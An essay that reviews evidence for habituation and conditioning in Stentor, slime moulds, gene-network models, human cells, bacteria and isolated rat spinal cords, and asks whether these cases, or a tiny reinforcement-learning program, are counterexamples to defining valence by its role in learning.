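The species probably mattered, since a cell that swims off at once can't show the earlier steps. *Stentor coeruleus* stays anchored long enough for habituation experiments, although Ramdas and colleagues had to leave out cells that detached. But Reynierse and Walsh were also testing for conditioning in 1967, which Jennings had not claimed, and carmine usually failed in 2019 even with the right species. The 2019 study supports Jennings's sequence but doesn't show exactly why the 1967 attempt failed. A direct test would give both species both irritants.

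It is also doubtful that the sequence involves learning. Marshall told Williams, in *Single-Celled Organism Appears to Make Decisions*, that it shows a cell choosing among several responses in a defined order. Dexter and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from habituation and conditioning. At the last stage, the cells behaved as if they had no memory. After each contraction, a cell had about a 50% chance of letting go, however many times it had contracted before.

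### The slime mould and the bitter bridge

*Physarum polycephalum* is a yellow slime mould that lives in damp places such as forest litter. In its feeding stage it is a single giant cell with many nuclei, and it extends parts of its body to search for food. It is famous for solving mazes, but that need not involve learning. In the best-known experiment, it filled a whole maze and then withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until a single tube joined two pieces of food. The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* points out that researchers have never given a slime mould the same maze twice, so nobody knows whether it would improve. *Physarum* also avoids its own slime trails, which spares it from searching the same ground again. The trails serve as a kind of memory outside the organism.

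Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, tested for learning more directly. Each day for five days, 410 slime moulds had to cross a fresh 13-millimetre bridge of agar jelly to reach food. The bridge was plain for 200 of them, contained quinine for 140 and contained caffeine for 70. Quinine and caffeine are bitter and repel *Physarum*, but were too dilute here to stop it from crossing.

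On the first day, slime moulds with a plain bridge took about an hour to enter it and another hour to cross. Those with quinine took two and a half hours to enter and four to cross, and they crossed in a thin strand instead of spreading out. Those with caffeine took almost five hours to enter but then crossed at normal speed. Over the following days, the quinine and caffeine groups both entered sooner and spread more widely, and the quinine group eventually crossed twice as fast as it had at first. By the sixth day, both groups spread about as widely as the controls did on plain agar, although the quinine group was still somewhat slow to cross and the caffeine group somewhat slow to enter.

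The team also swapped the repellents on the sixth day. Slime moulds habituated to quinine avoided caffeine as strongly as untrained ones did, and those habituated to caffeine avoided quinine. After two days with plain bridges, the aversion returned completely for quinine but only partly for caffeine.

The swap shows that the slime moulds were not generally exhausted or insensitive. It can't rule out a loss of sensitivity to one substance, because a slime mould whose quinine receptors had stopped working would still avoid caffeine. Boisseau and colleagues suggest that the change happens in the sensors. The team also didn't present the original repellent again straight after the swap, as the usual test for fatigue requires.

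Yoneoka and Takamatsu (2023), at Waseda University in Tokyo, repeated the basic effect in *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium*. They trained slime moulds for four days with quinine an eighth as concentrated as in the original study. The slime moulds covered more of the bridge each day, as in that study. They did not cross significantly faster, but the controls slowed down, so the quinine group became faster relative to the controls. The area covered is the better evidence, because the relative speed partly reflects whatever slowed the controls. The researchers did not test for recovery or switch to another repellent, and they note that they do not use "habituation" in its original psychological sense.

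### Is absorbed salt a memory?

Audrey Dussutour's team next showed that the change can pass between individuals. Quanta Magazine (2018) reports that untrained slime moulds acquired the learned behaviour by fusing with trained ones. Fused slime moulds share their contents, so a chemical flowing from one to the other could explain the result without any teaching.

Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues looked for such a chemical in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds* (2019), using salt as the repellent. According to CNRS News' *Slime mould absorbs substances to memorise them*, slime moulds that had crossed salty ground for six days contained ten times as much salt as untrained ones. In neutral surroundings, they excreted the salt within two days and lost the habituation. But if they dried into a dormant state, they kept the salt for a month and were still habituated when the team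 revived them.

The team then injected salt solution directly into untrained slime moulds. ScienceAlert reports that ten received salt solution and ten received water. Within two hours, those given salt behaved like slime moulds trained for six days. The team took this as evidence that the absorbed salt is itself the memory.

The injection result may be better evidence that there was no memory. Someone who drinks coffee every day becomes less sensitive to caffeine, but few people would say that the body had learned to ignore it. A slime mould full of salt may likewise be less repelled by a salty bridge because the bridge is closer to its own salt concentration. On this account, repeated exposure matters only because it gets salt into the organism, which an injection does just as well.

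Every memory has some physical basis, so finding that basis does not rule out memory. But the slime mould's supposed record is the original stimulus, still present inside the organism, whereas a tap leaves no substance in *Stentor*, so the cell must keep a record by changing its own molecules. The definition of learning that Gershman and colleagues use might include the slime mould's case, but they concede that the definition is too broad.

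Quinine may work in the same way. Absorption would explain why slime moulds trained on quinine still avoided caffeine, and why their aversion to quinine returned after two days without it. Yoneoka and Takamatsu argue that absorption can't be the full explanation. Training changed the slime mould's internal network of tubes from a branching tree to a mesh. When the researchers cut the network after training and let it heal, the slime moulds spread less on the quinine bridge and crossed it more slowly, although any absorbed quinine should still have been inside them.

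The cut slime moulds might have done worse only because cutting weakened them. Cutting made little difference on plain bridges, but those are easier to cross. The team also turned some trained slime moulds by 90 or 180 degrees without cutting them, and these did worse too. Injury can't explain that result, but an uneven distribution of quinine might, because turning a slime mould brings a different part of it to the bridge.

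Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*. They propose that the memory is a chemical that controls contraction, and that its level carries over from one day to the next. Their model reproduces the crossing times from 2016, but it does not show whether this chemical or absorbed quinine is responsible.

A better experiment would give two groups the same total amount of a repellent, one group in a single long exposure and the other in daily crossings, and check that both ended up with the same amount inside them. Habituation in animals depends on how stimuli are spaced, so a difference in behaviour would suggest learning. If the groups behaved alike, tolerance would be the simpler explanation.

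### Anticipation and association

Two further claims about *Physarum* go beyond habituation. In 2008 Saigusa and colleagues exposed slime moulds to three cold, dry spells at regular intervals. The slime moulds slowed down during each one, and slowed again when a fourth would have been due, although conditions stayed warm and damp. Saigusa's team explained this with a model of internal rhythms. *Physarum* pulses constantly as fluid flows back and forth through its tubes, and if it also has slower rhythms, regular cold spells could synchronise them. The organism would then keep slowing down on schedule for a while after the cold spells stopped.

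Pavlov's dogs could also learn to expect food at regular times without a bell, so this kind of anticipation might count as conditioning. But a much simpler possibility is that the slowing is an after-effect of a rhythm. It would help to know whether the slowing follows the training interval across a wide range of intervals, or appears only at those that suit the organism's own rhythms.

In 2011 Shirakawa and colleagues reported associative learning in slime moulds. Slime moulds usually move towards warmth, but after training with food in the cold, they seemed to prefer the cooler side. Cold exposure alone could change an organism's temperature preference, so the result is evidence of association only if an unpaired control group does not change in the same way.

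Chris Reid of Macquarie University, who studies slime moulds and wrote *Thoughts from the forest floor*, told The Transmitter that *Physarum* has yet to show any convincing signs of associative learning, though he found the experiments on such learning in amoebae particularly convincing. He also accepts that *Physarum* habituates and makes complex choices.

### How independent are the replications?

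Each finding's grade in the table depends on whether a separate team has obtained it. For *Stentor*, the Harvard and San Francisco teams built their own equipment and collected their own data, but Rajan and Marshall helped the Harvard team with its cultures. Markel asked Gagliano for similar help with the pea experiment and did not get it.

| Finding | Evidence | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|
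| *Stentor coeruleus* habituates to taps | Wood; Rajan and colleagues; Ramdas and colleagues | Strong |
| It habituates faster the second time | Wood; Rajan and Marshall; Ramdas and colleagues | Strong for the effect; only the Harvard team has used the new analysis to exclude incomplete recovery |
| Individual cells switch abruptly | Rajan and colleagues; Ramdas and colleagues | Moderate: clearest with taps a minute apart |
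| Blocking new proteins speeds habituation | Rajan and colleagues (2026) | None known |
| *Stentor roeseli* avoids an irritant in a typical order | Jennings; Dexter and colleagues | Moderate: one success, with a different irritant |
| *Physarum* avoids quinine less after repeated crossings | Boisseau and colleagues; Yoneoka and Takamatsu | Moderate: clear for area, weaker for speed |
| The change is specific to one repellent and fades with rest | Boisseau and colleagues | None known |
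| Fusion or absorbed salt transfers the change | Dussutour's team | None known |
| *Physarum* anticipates cold spells | Saigusa and colleagues | None known |
| *Physarum* learns to associate cold with food | Shirakawa and colleagues | None known |

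## How simple can a system be and still be conditioned?

One reason to doubt reports of conditioning in *Paramecium* or *Stentor* is that a single cell seems to lack the machinery for learning. Judith Van Houten's objection about the physiology of *Paramecium* is a version of this argument. Mathematical models largely remove this doubt, although they cannot show that any real cell learns in the way they describe. In the models, habituation needs only one quantity that builds up and drains away, and a handful of reacting molecules is enough for a simple kind of Pavlovian conditioning.

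### One quantity that leaks

Imagine a bucket with a hole in it. Each stimulus pours in some water, the water drains out, and the organism responds less when the bucket is fuller. Engineers call such a quantity a leaky integrator. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2024), in *Minimal motifs for habituating systems*, show that one leaky integrator is enough for habituation and recovery. If $u$ is the strength of the stimulus, $x$ the level in the bucket and $y$ the response, then

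$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \beta u - \alpha x, \qquad y = \frac{u}{1+x^2}$$

where $\beta$ sets how fast a stimulus raises the level and $\alpha$ how fast the level drains. In a cell, $x$ could be the amount of a molecule that the cell makes when stimulated and that steadily breaks down.

In one of their examples, $\beta$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and a stimulus of strength 5 comes on for the first fifth of each time unit. With these settings, about 90% of the old level remains when the next stimulus arrives, and the last stimulus has added about 0.46:

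$$x_{\text{next}} = 0.905\,x + 0.457$$

| Stimulus | Level when it arrives | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 1.4 |
| 6, after ten missed stimuli | 0.70 | 3.4 |

The response falls by more than two-thirds over five stimuli and then partly recovers. After a longer rest, it would return to 5. More frequent stimuli would make the response fall further, because the level would have less time to drain between them.

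The second equation has to be nonlinear. In a linear system, the effects of separate stimuli add up, so the second response would be a full copy of the first plus whatever remained of it. If responses cannot be negative, the second could never be smaller than the first. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann, 2026) uses a similar argument to rule out all such linear systems.

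Nothing in the equations is specific to living things. *A minimal dynamical system and analog* (2024), by the same three researchers, describes an electronic version. The output voltage of a circuit with a resistor, a capacitor and diodes falls over repeated pulses and recovers when the pulses stop. If this circuit does not learn, then learning must require more than this pattern of responses.

### Why faster relearning takes a second quantity

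If the stimuli resume after the ten-unit rest, the five responses are 3.4, 2.3, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0, each lower than its counterpart in the first series. Smart and colleagues count this as potentiation, the faster relearning that *Stentor* shows. But the second series follows the same curve as the first, and its responses are lower because the bucket is already partly full when it starts. In this model, a response of 2.8 always means that the level is 0.87, so the next response is always 2.0 in either series.

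*Stentor* does more than that, since it relearns faster even from the same level of response. Something besides that level must therefore carry over from the first series. Suppose that each stimulus also raises a second quantity, which drains much more slowly and makes later stimuli add more to $x$. After a long rest, $x$ is back at zero, but enough of the second quantity remains that each stimulus now adds 0.69 (an invented figure) instead of 0.46. If the second quantity stays roughly constant during the new series, the responses are 5.0, 3.4, 1.8, 1.1 and 0.8. The first response is at full strength, so a single test stimulus would reveal no memory, but the response then falls much faster than it did the first time.

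John Staddon, who developed the first mathematical models of habituation in the 1990s, had a different reason for adding a second unit. Animals recover from habituation faster after frequent stimuli than after widely spaced ones. A single unit does the opposite, because frequent stimuli fill it higher and it then takes longer to empty. Staddon therefore put a fast unit in front of a slow one. Frequent stimuli keep the fast unit nearly full, so little gets through to the slow unit, which then has less to drain. When stimuli are widely spaced, the fast unit is almost empty each time, so they pass through to the slow one.

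*Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning* (Eckert, Vidal-Saez and colleagues, 2024) builds this arrangement from chemical reactions that could plausibly occur in a cell. Its units are proteins that enzymes switch on and off by adding and removing chemical tags. One memory protein switches off 26 times more slowly than the other. The model counted as habituated once successive responses differed by less than 1%. With a stimulus every 15 time units, habituation took 14 stimuli and recovery took 1,549 time units. With a stimulus every 25 time units, habituation took 25 stimuli and recovery took 2,063 time units.

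When stimulation resumed halfway through a recovery, the model habituated in 10 stimuli instead of 14, because much of the slow protein was still active. The response had also not fully recovered, so this test can't show whether the model learned faster or started out partly habituated. But a model with two memories can give the same response with different amounts of each memory, which a single leaky integrator cannot do.

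Rajan and Marshall point out in *Cellular cognition* that the proteins in this model are abstract. The model also does not cover the recovery of a habituated response after a different stimulus. Their own model of *Stentor* ties the two timescales to physical processes. According to Marshall, the cell quickly moves touch receptors between its surface and its interior, but makes and breaks down receptor protein slowly. That would fit the finding that *Stentor* stays habituated longer when drugs block protein production.

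### A circuit for Pavlovian conditioning

*Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* (Fernando et al., 2008) describes a set of genes that could carry out Pavlovian conditioning inside a bacterium.

The circuit has two inputs, both small molecules that enter the cell. The first, $u_1$, plays the part of Pavlov's food, and the second, $u_2$, the part of the bell. The output is a protein, $p$, which corresponds to salivation. Each input has its own repressor, a protein that blocks genes, and its own "weight" molecule, $w_1$ or $w_2$, which acts like the strength of a connection between neurons. The circuit then works as follows:

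1. An input molecule binds to its repressor and so unblocks the genes on its own side of the circuit.
2. To make the output, the cell also needs that input's weight molecule. It always makes some $w_1$, so the food molecule produces the output without training. It has no $w_2$, so the bell molecule alone does nothing.
3. The output protein switches on production of a weight molecule, but only where an input has removed the repressor. If both inputs are present, the food molecule produces the output, and the output causes the cell to make $w_2$.
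4. When the inputs leave, the output soon disappears, but $w_2$ breaks down slowly. While enough of it remains, the bell molecule alone produces the output.

The third and fourth steps are in the equation for the bell's weight, where $r_2$ is the amount of the bell's repressor:

$$\frac{dw_2}{dt} = v_w\left(\frac{p^2}{K_p^2+p^2}\right)\left(1-\frac{r_2^2}{K_r^2+r_2^2}\right) - \delta_w w_2$$

The first bracket rises from near 0 to near 1 as the output accumulates. The second is near 0 while the repressor is abundant and rises towards 1 when the bell molecule binds the repressor. Because the brackets are multiplied, the cell makes $w_2$ only when the output and the bell molecule are both present. The constant $v_w$ is the maximum rate of production, and the last term is a leak. So $w_2$ is another leaky integrator, but it adds up coincidences instead of single stimuli.

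The team simulated the circuit with 20-minute pulses. The food molecule produced the output, but the bell molecule, which arrived about 47 minutes after the food molecule had gone, did not. The team then gave both together, and more than eight hours later the bell molecule alone produced the output. The circuit kept this ability for about 10.5 hours. That the bell molecule failed before the pairing is a small check for sensitisation, because exposure to the food molecule had not made the circuit respond to anything that followed.

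This is still a limited kind of conditioning. The cell makes $w_2$ only while the bell molecule and the output are both present, so a bell that stopped well before the food arrived would produce no learning. The circuit also doesn't compute a prediction error, so a second cue presented alongside a learned one would still gain weight.

Extinction is a bigger difference. A dog that keeps hearing the bell without food stops salivating. Fernando and colleagues say that their circuit shows extinction too, but $w_2$ breaks down over time whether or not the bell molecule is present, which is forgetting rather than extinction. Giving the bell molecule alone while enough $w_2$ remained would produce the output, which would then produce more $w_2$. By the team's own analysis, a bell molecule that stayed in the cell could keep the output on indefinitely.

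The circuit is also too slow to explain how a *Paramecium* learned from four-second vibrations, because an input has to last at least five minutes to have any effect. The team sketched a faster version that adds chemical tags to existing proteins instead of making new ones. They also drafted half of the gene circuit for *E. coli*, with a low dose of the antibiotic tetracycline as an input and a fluorescent protein to make the output visible.

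### Training gene networks on a computer

Fernando's team designed its circuit to learn. Michael Levin's group at Tufts University has instead looked for learning in models of gene regulatory networks, in which genes raise or lower one another's activity. For *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models* (2022), Biswas and colleagues tested 35 biological models and 500 random networks.

They treated any gene as a possible unconditioned stimulus, any other as the response, and any third as a possible conditioned stimulus. They stimulated a gene by changing its activity, and tested whether a gene that did not initially affect the response would do so after being stimulated together with one that did. A network of $N$ genes has $N(N-1)(N-2)$ ways to assign these roles, which is six for three genes, 720 for ten and 6,840 for 20. A large network might therefore contain a trainable trio by luck,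 so the random networks matter as a comparison. If they learned as well as the biological ones, that would suggest that complicated networks tend to learn whether or not evolution has favoured it.

This kind of learning can occur without changing the connections between genes. In *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, a 2025 preprint, further stimuli could erase a simulated memory while every connection stayed in place, so the memory must lie in the activity of the genes. Training presumably moves the network into a different stable pattern of activity, in which the previously neutral gene has a new effect.

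Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, report that training also raises causal emergence, a measure of how much a system's behaviour as a whole exceeds what its separate parts can account for. This measure describes how a network is organised and does not indicate that anything in the network is good or bad for a cell.

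These simulations model little beyond gene activity, with no cell that moves, feeds or suffers damage, and no action that brings a reward. The researchers also choose which gene to call the unconditioned stimulus, and a gene qualifies if changing it changes the response. Pavlov, by contrast, used food, which mattered to the dog before the experiment began. A test in living cells might pair two drugs that act on the chosen genes and compare the result with cells given the same drugs at separate times.

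### Human cells and bacteria

Some experiments on living cells have found effects that resemble learning but are not conditioning. In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024) found an advantage for spaced practice, like that in people and bees, in two lines of human cells that are not neurons. They gave the cells pulses of two chemicals that activate signalling pathways inside cells, forskolin and phorbol ester, separately or together. As a stand-in for memory, they used the activity of luciferase, a light-producing enzyme whose gene they had added to the cells. Four spaced pulses of either chemical produced a stronger and longer-lasting response than one continuous pulse. According to *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, an account on the publisher's website, the continuous pulse lasted as long as the spaced pulses combined.

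The experiment compared two ways of timing the same treatment, with no cue for the cells to learn about. A spacing effect doesn't require a complex mechanism either. In the leaky integrator above, four pulses far enough apart for the level to drain completely give a total response of about 3.7 (response size multiplied by duration). One continuous pulse of the same total length gives about 2.2, because the level builds up and suppresses the later part of the response. This explains why the response to spaced pulses is stronger, but not why it lasts longer afterwards. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) presents minimal genetic circuits for the spacing effect, habituation and sensitisation.

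Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* reports a 2026 study in which Josiah Kratz and colleagues followed individual *E. coli* cells as they switched between nutrient-rich and nutrient-poor surroundings. Cells that had been through rapid changes adapted better than cells from more stable surroundings. Kratz concludes that bacterial growth depends on past environments as well as the present one.

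That is evidence of memory in a broad sense, but no stimulus signalled that the nutrients were about to change. The cells might have kept some of the proteins they needed for both conditions. To test for conditioning, researchers could add a harmless chemical shortly before each supply of rich nutrients, with an unpaired control, and see whether the bacteria later prepared for rich nutrients when the chemical was added alone.

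### From "could learn" to "has learned"

Chemistry is so flexible that it is easy to show a cell could learn something. Fernando and colleagues note that chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation, including that of a neural network. Some of the parts needed for learning already exist in living cells. *Synthetic biology routes to bio-artificial intelligence*, a 2016 review, describes a genetic switch made of two genes whose proteins block each other, so that a brief pulse puts the cell into a lasting state. The review also explains how engineers might combine gene networks into a system that learns associations. But a bacterium with an engineered learning circuit would not be evidence that wild bacteria have one.

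Natural selection may have done little to favor conditioning in bacteria. If low oxygen follows warmth for many generations, a bacterium can inherit the right response. Learning helps only if the useful cue changes within a cell's lifetime, and Fernando and colleagues suggest that bacteria may rarely meet such conditions, or that the machinery may use too many of the cell's resources. A bacterium would also usually divide before the 10.5 hours had passed, although its offspring might inherit some of the weight molecule. These considerations apply less to *Paramecium* and *Stentor*, which are much larger and divide less often.

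The models therefore make positive results in cells more believable, but they cannot make up for a missing control, as in the amoeba study, or a failed replication, as with the peas.

### Is there a reward signal?

None of these models has a separate signal for reward or punishment. In the habituation models, the stored quantity reflects how much stimulation has arrived, and it would be the same for a harmless tap and a harmful one. In Levin's networks, the unconditioned stimulus is a gene that affects another gene. The 2013 model in *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* seems to come closer, because it treats stresses such as heat and toxic chemicals as a cell's counterpart to painful stimuli. But heat could trigger a response without anything in the cell representing it as bad.

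The output protein in Fernando's circuit is the best candidate for a reward signal, because its presence allows the cell to strengthen any input that is also present. It might count as one under a very loose definition of reward. But the protein is also the response, and it appears just as readily when a learned cue comes without food, so it could not be the prediction error in Schroeder's theory. Relabelling the food molecule as a poison and the output as an escape response would leave every equation the same.

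A circuit with a prediction error might not need to be much more complicated. A cell could make one molecule in response to food and another in response to cues that had previously come with food. If the two molecules destroyed each other in pairs, any surplus of the first would correspond to food that the cues had not predicted, and the cell could use that surplus to strengthen its response to whatever cues were present. Some models of how cells keep a quantity steady use two molecules that eliminate each other in this way. The lack of a reward signal in the existing models is weak evidence that cells lack one, because the modellers were trying to explain habituation or simple association, and neither requires it.

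## Is learning without neurons the strongest counterexample?

A good counterexample to a definition of valence must meet the definition, rest on secure facts, and be something people are confident has no valence. Most people are confident that peas feel nothing, but the evidence that peas can learn by association is poor, and such learning would meet only the loosest reinforcement definition. The evidence for learning in *Paramecium* is better, but that learning would also meet only the loosest definition. A rat's spinal cord that surgeons have cut off from the brain, or a computer program a few lines long, may be a better counterexample.

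### Does the critic need a real case?

A definition of valence by its role in learning covers anything that could play that role, whether or not it exists. So perhaps the critic doesn't need the experiments and can instead imagine a bacterium that contains Fernando's circuit for Pavlovian conditioning. If the bacterium would have no pleasant or unpleasant states, playing that role is not enough for valence. The argument requires only that such a cell is possible, which is hard to deny given the models. Markel's failed replication in peas then doesn't help the definition, because the argument doesn't depend on whether peas can learn.

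This works well against an account of what the word "pleasure" means, but less well against a theory of what pleasure is in nature. The philosopher David Papineau gives the reason in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, where he defends a different theory, that beliefs get their content from a history of natural selection. Swampman is an imaginary perfect replica of a human being who assembles by fluke in a swamp. He has no such history, so on this theory he has no beliefs, although most people would say that he does.

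Papineau replies that Swampman is irrelevant because he doesn't exist. When chemists say that water is H₂O, they are talking about the liquid people actually drink, so an imaginary liquid that looked and tasted the same wouldn't refute them. Papineau thinks real cases do threaten a theory. A theorist can explain away a few of them to keep the theory simple, but if there were plenty, the theory would be false.

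Schroeder could say the same about desire, since his book, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, assumes that everyday words may name natural kinds whose natures remain to be discovered. Richmond's *What really lives in the swamp* describes a related reply that uses Ruth Millikan's notion of a "real kind", a group whose members are alike for a reason, so that what scientists learn about some holds for the rest. On this view, Swampman does not belong to the same kind as people because he is like them only by accident.

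The parallel with Swampman is not exact, though, because a conditioned cell would have the hidden nature that the theory specifies but lack the familiar signs, whereas Swampman has the signs without the nature. The cell is more like steam, which people accept is water once they know what it is made of, even though it doesn't look like something to drink. People defer to chemists about steam because the chemistry explains so much else. No theory of valence has earned that much deference yet, which weakens any hope a theorist might have that people would come to accept valence in a cell in the same way.

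Imagined cases have another weakness. People are sure that cells feel nothing because of what they know about ordinary cells, but a cell that met Rolls's definition would have to learn arbitrary new actions and perform them to get a reward. Such a cell would be much more like an animal, and it is less obvious that nothing would be pleasant or unpleasant for it. Likewise, if a botanist showed that peas could learn almost any action to get light, peas would meet the definition better, but some people would also start to wonder whether peas feel anything.

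An imagined cell is therefore enough of a counterexample to the claim that "pleasure" just means reinforcement, but a critic of a theory like Schroeder's would do better with a real case.

### A spinal cord without a brain

James Grau's laboratory at Texas A&M University cuts the spinal cords of rats at chest level. The lower part of the cord still controls the hind legs, but it no longer exchanges signals with the brain. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2012) describes how the laboratory trains this lower part. Each rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging free and an electrode taped to one paw. When the leg droops, the electrode touches salt water and completes a circuit, which triggers a shock to a muscle in that leg. The shock makes the leg bend, which lifts the electrode out of the water and ends the shock.

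Over 30 minutes, the leg stays up for longer and longer at a time. To check that this depends on the link between the leg's position and the shock, the team runs a second rat alongside each trained one. This "yoked" rat gets a shock whenever the trained rat does, and for just as long, wherever its own leg is. Its leg doesn't stay up for longer as the session goes on.

The psychologists Church and Lerner pointed out a flaw in early versions of the experiment. Even if neither leg can learn, and both simply droop and jerk up when shocked, the yoked rat's leg will spend more time in the water. The trained rat's leg gets a shock as soon as it touches the water, but the yoked leg, if it droops first, stays in until the trained leg comes down too. An experimenter who measures only time in the water will therefore mistake this difference for learning.

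Grau's team measured the length of each bend instead. If the leg spends $T$ seconds of a given minute in the water and bends $n$ times, the average is

$$D = \frac{60 - T}{n + 1}$$

To take invented numbers, a leg that bends 30 times in a minute, after shocks of 0.08 seconds each, has an average of about 1.9 seconds. If it bends only five times, the average is about 9.9 seconds. A trained leg that could not learn would bend more often than its yoked partner, so its bends should be shorter. They were longer. (This held at moderate shock strengths. With very strong shocks, the legs did behave mechanically.)

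Learning disappeared when the team delayed the start of the shock by a tenth of a second, but not when they delayed only the end. So the rats kept the leg up because drooping it had brought on a shock, which is punishment, not because lifting it had ended one. When the team later let both groups control the shock, the trained rats relearned faster than rats that had never been shocked, and the yoked rats failed to learn at all. About six minutes of uncontrollable shocks, even to the tail, can block this learning for up to two days.

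The cord also shows Pavlovian conditioning. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which a weak stimulus to one nerve in the leg came just before a strong stimulus to another. The response to the weak stimulus grew, compared with an unpaired control. It did not grow if the strong stimulus came first, and it faded when the weak one came alone. The weak stimulus caused a slight bend from the start, so this could be alpha conditioning. Grau and colleagues answer that supposedly neutral cues in ordinary animal experiments usually have some such effect too.

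Other laboratories have also found the difference between trained and yoked animals. RIKEN's *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought* reports a 2024 study in mice by Aya Takeoka and colleagues. The trained legs learned to stay up within ten minutes and still showed the effect a day later. By switching off different groups of neurons in the cord, the team found that learning required one group and recall required another. No experiment on conditioning in a plant or a single cell has comparable support.

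The spinal cord's learning doesn't fit the definitions well. Grau and colleagues (2012) say they can't choose whether the same shock trains bending or straightening, and can't train one response with a variety of rewards and punishments. Rolls requires that the trained act could have been almost any act, but the cord has only the bend that the shock already causes. The team also suggests that the underlying learning is Pavlovian. The sense of the leg's position could serve as the cue and the shock as the unconditioned stimulus, so that the drooping leg bends again as it nears the angle that triggers the shock. Prinz's theory requires something that marks the shock as bad, and this account includes nothing that does.

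Another result is somewhat relevant to Schroeder's view. When a weak cue and a more noticeable one came together before a shock, the spinal cord learned less about the weak one. We would expect this if both cues shared a single prediction error, but the stronger cue might simply have masked the weaker one.

Some of what looks like the cord's memory is outside the cord. After training, the team removed the stretch of cord that the leg needs for learning, and the leg still stayed up. It fell when they applied curare, a drug that stops nerves from activating muscles. Training had apparently strengthened the junction between nerve and muscle. This makes it harder to believe that the raised leg expresses a lasting "Less of this!" in the cord.

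Grau and colleagues write that the rats perceive no pain, because the fibres that would carry the signal to the brain are gone. That settles whether the brain feels anything, but not quite whether the cord does. When a person with a severed cord reports feeling nothing below the waist, that report also covers only the part of the nervous system that can produce speech.

Physiologists had a similar argument in the nineteenth century. In 1853 Eduard Pflüger showed that decapitated animals behave in ways that seem purposive. Klein (2016) explains that this caused trouble because many people, including Pflüger's ally Lewes, took purposive behaviour as a mark of consciousness. *The curious case of the decapitated frog* notes that a headless frog is conscious on Lewes's view, and that one way to avoid this conclusion is to stop treating purposive behaviour as a mark of consciousness. The argument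 from peas has the same structure, with learning in place of purposive behaviour and valence in place of consciousness.

Most people today would side against Lewes, though some philosophers credit the spinal cord with more than reflexes. The blog post *Refining "We need a MotC" 2* (2010) reports that Allen, Grau and Meagher count the cord's conditioning as cognition outside the brain, and that Adams and Aizawa have no objection to cognition there. But showing cognition in that sense falls far short of showing pain.

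### A program that meets the definition by design

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and becomes more likely to choose actions that have brought higher rewards. Such a program can be tiny. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between actions A and B and stores a value for each. After each choice, it moves the chosen action's value by a fixed fraction of the prediction error, just as the dog's expectation of food moved in the bell example. If the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the program usually picks the action with the higher value but occasionally tries the other, it will soon choose A most of the time. If the programmer swaps the rewards, it will switch to B. The actions can be anything, such as moving a cursor or printing a word, so the program has the flexibility that the spinal cord lacks.

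The program would still fail the test in which an experimenter feeds a rat until it no longer wants pellets. It stores only how much reward A has produced, so it would keep choosing A until repeated bad results lowered that value, like a rat pressing a lever from habit. A programmer can fix this by storing separately that A leads to pellets and how much pellets are worth. The program then stops choosing A as soon as the worth of pellets drops to zero. To satisfy Prinz's account, the programmer can attach a plus or minus sign to the stored record of each stimulus and have the program seek more of what carries a plus. All of this takes only a few extra lines of code.

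The result also doesn't need replicating, because anyone can read the code. That leaves two ways to deny that the program meets the definitions. A theorist can say that a number in memory doesn't represent pellets or anything else. This view is respectable, but it is incompatible with the view that any state that reliably registers a stimulus represents it. Or a theorist can restrict the definition to living things. Carruthers already does something like this, because on his account valence represents what is biologically good or bad for an organism, and nothing is biologically good or bad for the program.

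A less obvious difficulty concerns the sign of the reward. Suppose the programmer subtracts 1 from both rewards and from both starting values. A now gives 0 and B gives −1, but every prediction error is unchanged, and so is every choice if the program chooses by the difference between the two values. Nothing in how the program learns or behaves shows whether A was pleasant or only less unpleasant than B. A defender can answer that valence goes with the prediction error, whose sign has not changed. But anyone who ties valence to the reward itself needs something besides learning to determine where pleasant stops and unpleasant begins.

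The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) does not think it is clear that the program has no valence. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, he argues that sentience comes in degrees, that programs of this kind carry out simplified versions of operations that matter to an animal's wellbeing, and that they therefore deserve a "very small but nonzero" amount of moral consideration. His claim is about programs that already existed in 2014.

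One of Tomasik's examples is a robot with three sensors, for light, temperature and energy. It compares the reward from each with its usual level, broadcasts whichever is furthest from normal to the rest of its program, and adjusts its behaviour. This fits the outline of global workspace theory, according to which a state is conscious if the brain broadcasts it widely. A broadcast reward far above normal would then be conscious pleasure. Tomasik expects most people to deny that the robot is sentient, but he thinks it is marginally sentient.

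If Tomasik is right that valence comes in degrees, our confidence that programs and pea plants lack it is less reliable than it seems. We may be good at telling a dog from a stone by intuition, but it is hard to see how we could tell something that feels no pleasure from something that feels a millionth as much as a dog.

Tomasik also explains that cases like this are easy to produce because, for any simple test for sentience, a programmer can write a trivial program that passes it. He recommends using many tests. That is good advice for a scientist who wants to know whether crabs feel pain, but a philosopher who defines valence as a certain role in learning is treating one test as sufficient. Since a trivial program passes that test, the philosopher must either accept that the program has valence or add something to the definition.

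Such cases are also less persuasive because they are so easy to produce. Herzog and Doerig, in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, object to a recent theory of consciousness because the functions it relies on "can be implemented without consciousness". If a toy program refutes reinforcement definitions, similar programs threaten most theories that explain a mental state by what it does. Some critics would welcome that, but their objection is then to that whole class of theories, of which reinforcement definitions are only one example.

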